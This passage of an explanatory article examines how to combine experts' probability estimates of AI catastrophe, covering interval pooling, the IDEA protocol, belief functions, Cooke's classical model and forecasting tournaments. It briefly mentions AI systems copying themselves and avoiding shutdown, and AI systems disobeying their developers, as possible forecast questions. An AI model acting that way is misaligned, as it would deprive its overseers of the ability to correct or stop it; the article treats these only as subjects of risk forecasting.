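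Whether to include the averages is controversial. Both experts reject 30%, so one could say that rejecting it is part of their common ground. Levi included the averages because they are possible ways to resolve the disagreement, and a group that has suspended judgement shouldn't rule those out in advance.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) point out in *Opinion Pooling* that a group using the hull makes only bets that every member approves of. If one expert says 10% and another says 50%, the group would pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if catastrophe occurs, and would sell one for more than $50. Both experts would approve of either trade. A group that used the average of 30% would sell the ticket for $35, and the expert at 50% would expect to lose $15. The drawback of the hull is that the group would neither buy nor sell at prices between $10 and $50.

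There is also an argument from accuracy. Pettigrew proved that if a pooled credence isn't a weighted average of the experts' credences, there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. If two experts say 10% and 50%, both expect 50% to be more accurate than 60%. Any number from 10% to 50% passes this test, because changing it would make at least one expert expect a less accurate result. The formula for combining independent evidence fails the test when it turns 15% and 20% into 4.2%. That doesn't make the formula wrong, since each expert is judging the result without the other's evidence.

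### More experts, wider range

Adding an expert can widen the hull but never narrow it. The five experts in the previous section gave answers from 0.01% to 95%, so their hull excludes almost nothing. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that someone who knows how the group pools could deliberately submit an extreme credence to stretch the range to something like 1% to 99%. Because the hull has no weights, the group can reduce that person's influence only by excluding them.

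The decision theorist Robert Nau objected to both the hull and the intersection because, as the group grows, the hull reflects the least informative opinions and the intersection reflects the most extreme ones. He thought a larger group should at least sometimes be able to give a more precise answer.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that this objection rests on a misunderstanding of their pool's purpose, which is to find common ground. They say that a larger group will find less of it, and that its members should reduce their uncertainty by investigating. This seems right for a committee about to start work, but a minister who has asked thirty experts probably wants to benefit from consulting so many.

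Investigation may not help much either, because shared evidence doesn't change the width of a range in log-odds. Reassuring evidence strong enough to divide the odds by 100 would turn a range of 5 to 90% into 0.05 to 8%. That range is far narrower in percentage points, but its top is about 160 times its bottom.

### Ranges for things people can measure

When the question is about a quantity that somebody can look up, researchers can test the rules. Glaser, Langer and Weber asked traders at a German bank and finance students for ranges they were 90% sure of, on questions such as the length of the river Orinoco. Among 95 of these people, the ranges contained the true answer 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Combining the ranges in random groups of up to 64 people gave these results:

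- Averaging the ends helped only a little, and so did taking the median of each end.
- The hull contained the truth almost every time in large groups, but it was often too wide to be useful.
- A compromise did much better than averaging. It uses the lower quartile of the bottom ends (a quarter of them are lower) and the upper quartile of the top ends. Groups of four gained nearly as much from it as larger ones.

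The quartile rule also did well with 80% ranges that Soll and Klayman had collected from students in Chicago. In groups of eight, the combined ranges contained the truth 81.5% of the time, while averaging never got above 65%. But the rule made ranges too wide for 63 business students forecasting share prices, whose individual 90% ranges had contained the actual price 82% of the time. For them, taking the median of the low ends and the median of the high ends worked best. The best rule therefore depends on how overconfident the experts are.

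*Combining Interval Forecasts* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler) used 90% ranges from 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm for five quantities, one to three months ahead. The hull again became too wide, and averages and medians stayed too narrow, even in groups of twenty. A better method was to turn each analyst's range into a bell curve, average the curves, and take a new range from the averaged curve.

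Lyon, Wintle and Burgman (2015), in *Collective wisdom*, compared methods of combining ranges across 15 experiments. Removing outliers and then averaging gave the most accurate estimates, and more complicated methods that used people's stated confidence did no better. They measured accuracy by how close the middle of the combined range came to the truth, so their result doesn't show whether the range had the right width.

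### Why nobody can check a range for doom

A range for the length of the Orinoco can be checked against the river's actual length. If someone gives a hundred such ranges and is 90% sure of each, about ninety should contain the true value. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome corresponds to a probability of 100% or 0%. Leike's range of "10 to 90%" contains neither number, so by this test it would miss whatever happened. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would contain the true value only if everyone died.

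A weaker test is possible when an expert gives the same range to many similar events, but not when there is only one event. If an expert gave "10 to 20%" to each of a thousand events, between 100 and 200 should happen. But even if 150 did, the right probability could have been 1% for some of the events and 60% for others.

So we can't tell whether the hull is too wide or the average is too narrow for p(doom). Researchers could ask the same experts for ranges on measurable quantities, such as the cost of AI-enabled cybercrime next year, and see how overconfident they are. Experts who are overconfident about next year's costs may well be overconfident about extinction too, but the test wouldn't prove it.

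### The IDEA protocol and its four questions

The IDEA protocol is a procedure for collecting estimates from a group. Its name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts study the question and give a first answer alone, then see everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, discuss them, and give a second answer alone. The organiser combines the second answers. For each quantity, experts answer four questions:

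1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth is between your lowest and highest values?

The fourth answer matters because a range that one expert is 60% sure of isn't comparable with one that another is 95% sure of. The usual remedy is to stretch or shrink every range around the best guess until all have the same confidence level. With a target level S and a stated confidence C:

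new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × S/C

new highest = best + (highest − best) × S/C

Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from an attack is $40 million, with a range of $20 million to $80 million and 60% confidence. Rescaled to 90% confidence, the range becomes $10 million to $100 million. The same rescaling can push a probability range below zero. For example, if the best guess is 10%, a range of 2% to 30% with 50% confidence would become −4% to 46%, so the organiser would have to cut it off at zero.

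It is also unclear what the fourth question means for a single event. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, use only the first three questions for event probabilities. They accept that the ends of the range have a clear meaning when the probability is a frequency, such as the share of patients who recover, but that critics can fairly object that the ends have no clear meaning for a unique event. Many researchers justify asking for a range anyway by saying that it makes people think harder about their best guess, but Hanea and colleagues say this needs more evidence.

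In December 2025, researchers from SaferAI and elsewhere published risk models based on the protocol. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a risk such as an AI-assisted cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts answer the four questions for each part, assuming an AI model of a given ability. The questions make more sense here than for p(doom), because the chance that an attack succeeds can be a frequency over many attacks.

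Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's four answers without stretching the ranges. For probabilities, they use a kind of curve limited to values between 0 and 100%. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the resulting damage, and repeats this many times.

Taking every value from the same expert matters. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 attacks with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attacks with a 10% chance each. Both predict ten successful attacks. If the computer drew the number of attacks from one expert and the chance of success from the other, it would sometimes get 100 successes and sometimes one. Choosing an expert at random for each value would give an average of about 30 successes, three times what either expert predicts.

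Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, in two rounds, and language models simulating experts gave estimates on a larger scale. The human experts differed greatly in confidence, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models gave narrower ranges and a lower total risk than the human experts did. For now, Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

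We can combine the original three ranges with the same kind of mixture if we read each as a second-order probability. Suppose each man thinks every number in his range is equally likely to be right. The mixture then has a median of 24%, a middle 90% that runs from 10% to 78%, and a mean of 32%, which is the only one of these figures that matters for a single bet.

### Lohn's belief functions

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks probability is the wrong tool when ignorance is the main problem. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes using belief functions, which come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A belief function divides a total of 1 into three parts:

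- C, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe
- N, the strength of the evidence against one
- I, ignorance

"Belief" in catastrophe is C, and its "plausibility" is C + I, which is all the probability that the evidence doesn't count against it. Lohn illustrates this with a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so belief is 1/6, or 17%, and plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%.

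He then takes two experts who give 15% and 20%. If both consider the rest evidence against catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Combining them starts with three calculations:

agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71 so that the total is 1. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The experts might instead mean that the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance. An analyst might also trust each expert only 30% and count the other 70% as ignorance.

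| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, from experts trusted 30% | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts trusted 30% | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Bayes' rule gives the same 4.2% if the experts have independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%. So when no expert admits to any ignorance, Dempster's rule doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a prior. Both rules also require independent evidence, which AI researchers rarely have. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic pool.

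We can apply the same procedure to the original three ranges by treating the bottom of each as belief and the top as plausibility. Leike's triplet is [0.1, 0.1, 0.8], Amodei's is [0.1, 0.75, 0.15] and Aaronson's is [0.05, 0.5, 0.45]. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 7% and a plausibility of 14%. All three original ranges include 20%, but the combined range doesn't, because the rule counts Amodei's and Aaronson's doubts as separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. With Yager's rule, the result depends on the order: the plausibility is 24% if we combine Leike's and Amodei's ranges first and 28% if we combine Amodei's and Aaronson's first.

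Lohn cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's warning that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, as the 20% illustrates. Pearl argued that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true.

Another computer scientist, Lotfi Zadeh, objected with a more dramatic example. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule instead gives the tumour a belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance. Part of the problem is that each doctor gave zero probability to the other's diagnosis, so multiplying their probabilities in the ordinary way would also leave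 only the tumour.

### From belief back to probability

To convert a triplet into a probability, Lohn uses

p = C/(C + N)

Lohn's formula ignores ignorance. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing but gets a probability of 25%, the same as an expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0]. If we split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the first expert's probability is 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The formula assumes that the evidence we lack would look like the evidence we have, which is reasonable for the unseen sides of some dice but much less so for future AI systems. It is also unstable, because raising the first expert's C from 0.001 to 0.003 doubles the probability to 50%, and it gives 0/0 when ignorance is complete.

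The choice affects one of Lohn's most interesting claims. The sceptical and worried groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together differed by a factor of 250, with probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in their evidence against it and their ignorance:

| Group | Triplet | Lohn's formula | Ignorance split evenly |
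| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
| Worried | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% |

With an even split, the same triplets produce probabilities that differ by only a factor of two, so the reconciliation depends on the formula. Lohn doubts that it describes these two groups, because their arguments suggest that the worried group really saw more evidence for catastrophe.

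He also acknowledges that the combination rules can give varied and strange results, and that no rule is always best. Experts may be worse at judging belief than probability because they have had less practice, and both are attempts to quantify the unknowable. His main aim is clearer communication. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. The answers would be useful even to someone who never applies Dempster's rule, because they distinguish "10%, with little evidence either way" from "10%, with strong evidence against".

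### Vague agreement and precise disagreement

Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which one person thinks something is 20% likely, another thinks it is 40% likely, and their pooled opinion is 20 to 40%. Two people who each said "20 to 40%" would have the same pooled opinion, so the pooled range doesn't show whether the two disagree or are both unsure.

People react differently to experts who agree on a vague answer than to experts who give conflicting precise ones. The psychologist Michael Smithson found in the 1990s that people tend to prefer the experts who agree and to find the conflicting ones less credible. Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums when expert groups either agreed on a range or gave different exact probabilities. The insurers tended to charge more for conflict when the risk was a flood or a hurricane, but less when it was a house fire,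 so conflict doesn't always alarm people more.

The difference between the two cases matters because a policymaker can ask experts why they disagree, and one of them may turn out to have made a mistake. If both are unsure, more research is likely to help more than a debate. Yager's rule also hides this difference, because it counts disagreement as ignorance. Neither expert in Lohn's example reported any ignorance, but the combined triplet assigns 0.29 to it, all from their disagreement.

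Roughly 57% of the variance in the mixture of the original three ranges comes from the width of the ranges themselves, mostly Leike's, and 43% comes from the distance between their midpoints. Listing the three ranges side by side would show much the same thing without any calculation.

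## Whom to weight when the outcome cannot be checked

A reader comparing Leike's, Amodei's and Aaronson's ranges may still want to know whose to trust most. You can give more weight to weather forecasters who have been right more often, but no one can build such a record on human extinction. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 20% and another at 0.12%. Survival would favour the second expert by a factor of only 1.25, because the first gave it an 80% chance and the second 99.88%.

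### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. They think that a forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a tested model or a personal track record, and that none of these is available for AI extinction.

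An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident record of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Nothing similar enough to AI extinction has happened to provide one. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) tries several candidates anyway, including the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, and gets starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range spans 7.6 units of log-odds, much more than Leike's 4.4, so the choice of class largely determines the answer.

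Neither an AI catastrophe nor a large asteroid impact has a close precedent in human history. But scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

A forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent track record. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with squared error.

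This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, another gives each one in a million, and none of the events happens. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. Tests made up only of rare events could therefore expose some exaggeration, though skill at forecasting them might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "experts feel it's about 10%" is a poor explanation to give a company that is no longer allowed to release its model. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

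### Deciding without a number

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who make decisions on complex topics already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent. A minister who wants to minimise expected losses and declines to buy it is acting as if the risk were below 1%.

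In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of Metaculus points out that "negligible" is also a forecast, but one that is harder to examine than a number. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said only "negligible, but I'd worry more after a big attack".

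A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk also needs evidence. Another approach, described in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, is to first work out how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be to justify a policy, and then ask whether it is that high.

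These replies show that policymakers can't avoid judging the risk, but not whether averaging experts' numbers is a good way to do it or which experts should get the most weight.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts when at least some answers can be checked is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed around 1990. The organiser mixes in test questions to which the organiser, but not the experts, knows the answers. For each quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

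These values create four bins. Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall into them about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the two scores. The calibration score starts from

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values in each bin, and p is the share that should be there. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, according to the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

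The information score rewards narrow ranges:

Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the scale that each bin covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the scale scores zero. The organiser averages this score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values in the four bins | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 5, 5, 6, 4 |
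| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| Typical answers on a scale of 0 to 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 47, 50, 53 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 | 2.21 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 61% | 39% | 0 |

Expert C gets no weight because the model drops anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the best score on the test questions. If these three experts put the chance of a disaster at 5%, 20% and 60%, the weighted average is 11%, compared with an unweighted average of 28%.

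The reliability of the weights depends on the test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the Classical Method probably needs more than ten. Questions count for less when they are related. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If one surprise affects many of the answers, even a well-calibrated expert can appear badly calibrated.

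The questions also need to come from the right field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution did much better than their students on technical questions but about the same on general knowledge. The paper also criticises an early comparison for testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. In later tests on held-back questions, performance weights still did better than equal weights.

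### The 2022 tournament and its first answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the best collection of test questions so far from people who also forecast extinction. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and AI, wrote down their reasons, and tried to persuade each other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, to which the table adds extinction caused by AI:

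| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.25% to 12%.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI progress that actually occurred:

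| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as independent and multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, whereas the olympiad result alone favours them by less than 4 to 1.

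The experts were worse on green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group typically beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

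The correlations between accuracy on these questions and various estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The results so far don't support trusting either superforecasters or AI experts more than the other group, though Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that superforecasters deserve more trust, if anyone does. More questions will resolve in 2030.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed another set of forecasts, which 421 people made for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of these people gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%. They also expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of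 $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though it lists only staff who agreed to publish their names. So a worried group can forecast AI progress well. But people who expected AI of that kind by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so the results don't favour either view.

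### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If better information about the near future could settle the disagreement, people who studied the question together should move closer. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern.

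Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from 333 to 208. Many participants said the arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement well, since each group could summarise the other's case.

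The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups' headline figures differed, but their answers to some other questions were close. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the worried group around 2045.

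This suggests that the tournament's benchmark questions test the wrong part of the forecast. Someone can predict AI's abilities perfectly and still be wrong about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. It would be better to test forecasters on how often AI systems disobey their developers in the next year, how long the developers take to notice, and what governments do afterwards. Even these tests would help only if such incidents resemble the failures that matter later.

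*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation for the stalemate in the tournament. The people most worried about AI may have been looking for confirmation where nobody could soon prove them wrong. That would explain why they made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. But so would a sincere belief that today's systems are safe and future ones won't be, which is almost exactly what Hubinger has said.

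### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring is designed to work without a known outcome. It pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to study the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their answers may be to study it carefully too. In a test on the effects of Covid policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

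Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this method works for extinction. It works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The tournament's published medians now give them an easier way. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other experts to say 3% again will earn the most by predicting 3%.

In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. They may have been better judges, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so someone with a low estimate who made this assumption could predict the group well, whatever the true risk.

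### Smaller harms and AI forecasters

Another substitute is to forecast smaller disasters, as AI models do in the Automated AI Risk Outlook, the project that Harford described. A disaster can reach one of the project's thresholds through deaths, illness or financial damage. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The models search the web, write short explanations and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), update their forecasts weekly.

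*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the median forecast from four models was a 0.47% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's human expert panel had given 2%.

It is hard to estimate how often large disasters will happen from how often small ones do. Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 100 people happen once a year. If incidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one that kills at least 800 million should happen about once in eight million years. If incidents a hundred times as deadly are a tenth as common, it should happen about once in 2,800 years. A few years of data on small incidents could easily fit both patterns. The same physics governs small and large asteroid impacts, but an AI system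 that could defeat humanity might cause no small disasters first.

We also don't know how good the AI forecasters are. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, but *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that top human forecasters still beat individual AI systems in Metaculus tournaments as of May. The four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may well have read the same human forecasts, so their median isn't an independent check on the experts.

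### Who gets asked

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Suppose attendees put the risk at 10% on average and everyone else puts it at 2%. The experts would then average 5.4% and the superforecasters 2.7%, even if expertise made no difference. That wouldn't show which figure is better, because people may join the movement after concluding that the risk is high.

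Self-selection can also skew the average. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that worry about AI attracts people to forecasting. About half of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Selection can also lower the average, for instance if worried researchers avoid jobs at AI companies and a survey recruits mainly from those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave these downward effects aside because they think people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but an analyst who wants an accurate average has to consider selection in both directions.

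### How many opinions a panel holds

Experts who have already deferred to each other can distort an average even if the organiser chooses them perfectly. Suppose one expert's independent impression is 50% and four others' is 5%. The logarithmic pool of the five is 8.7%. Now suppose the four defer to the first expert by moving halfway towards 50% in log-odds, to 18.7%. Pooling the five answers again gives 24%. The first expert now effectively has 60% of the weight instead of 20%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Deference may be common, since both groups in the 2023 project said they would treat their peers' changes of mind as strong evidence.

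Asking for independent impressions would reduce this problem, but experts who have read the same papers can still make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics, the design effect, shows how much this matters. If n experts' errors all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts.

| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
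| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The last two rows use the number of superforecasters in the tournament and the number of researchers in the AI Impacts survey. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent experts.

Nobody knows r for AI catastrophe, because calculating the correlation between experts' errors requires knowing the right answer. Wide disagreement doesn't prove that r is low, since a shared mistake could have shifted estimates ranging from 0.01% to 95% up or down by a similar amount in log-odds. Researchers could estimate r on questions about AI that resolve soon, but it may be higher for extinction, where experts can't use outcomes to correct a shared mistake.

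In the table, ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than 2,778 with a correlation of 0.3. An organiser who already has a hundred machine-learning researchers on a panel would therefore probably gain more from adding a few people with different training, sources and friends than from adding a thousand more machine-learning researchers.
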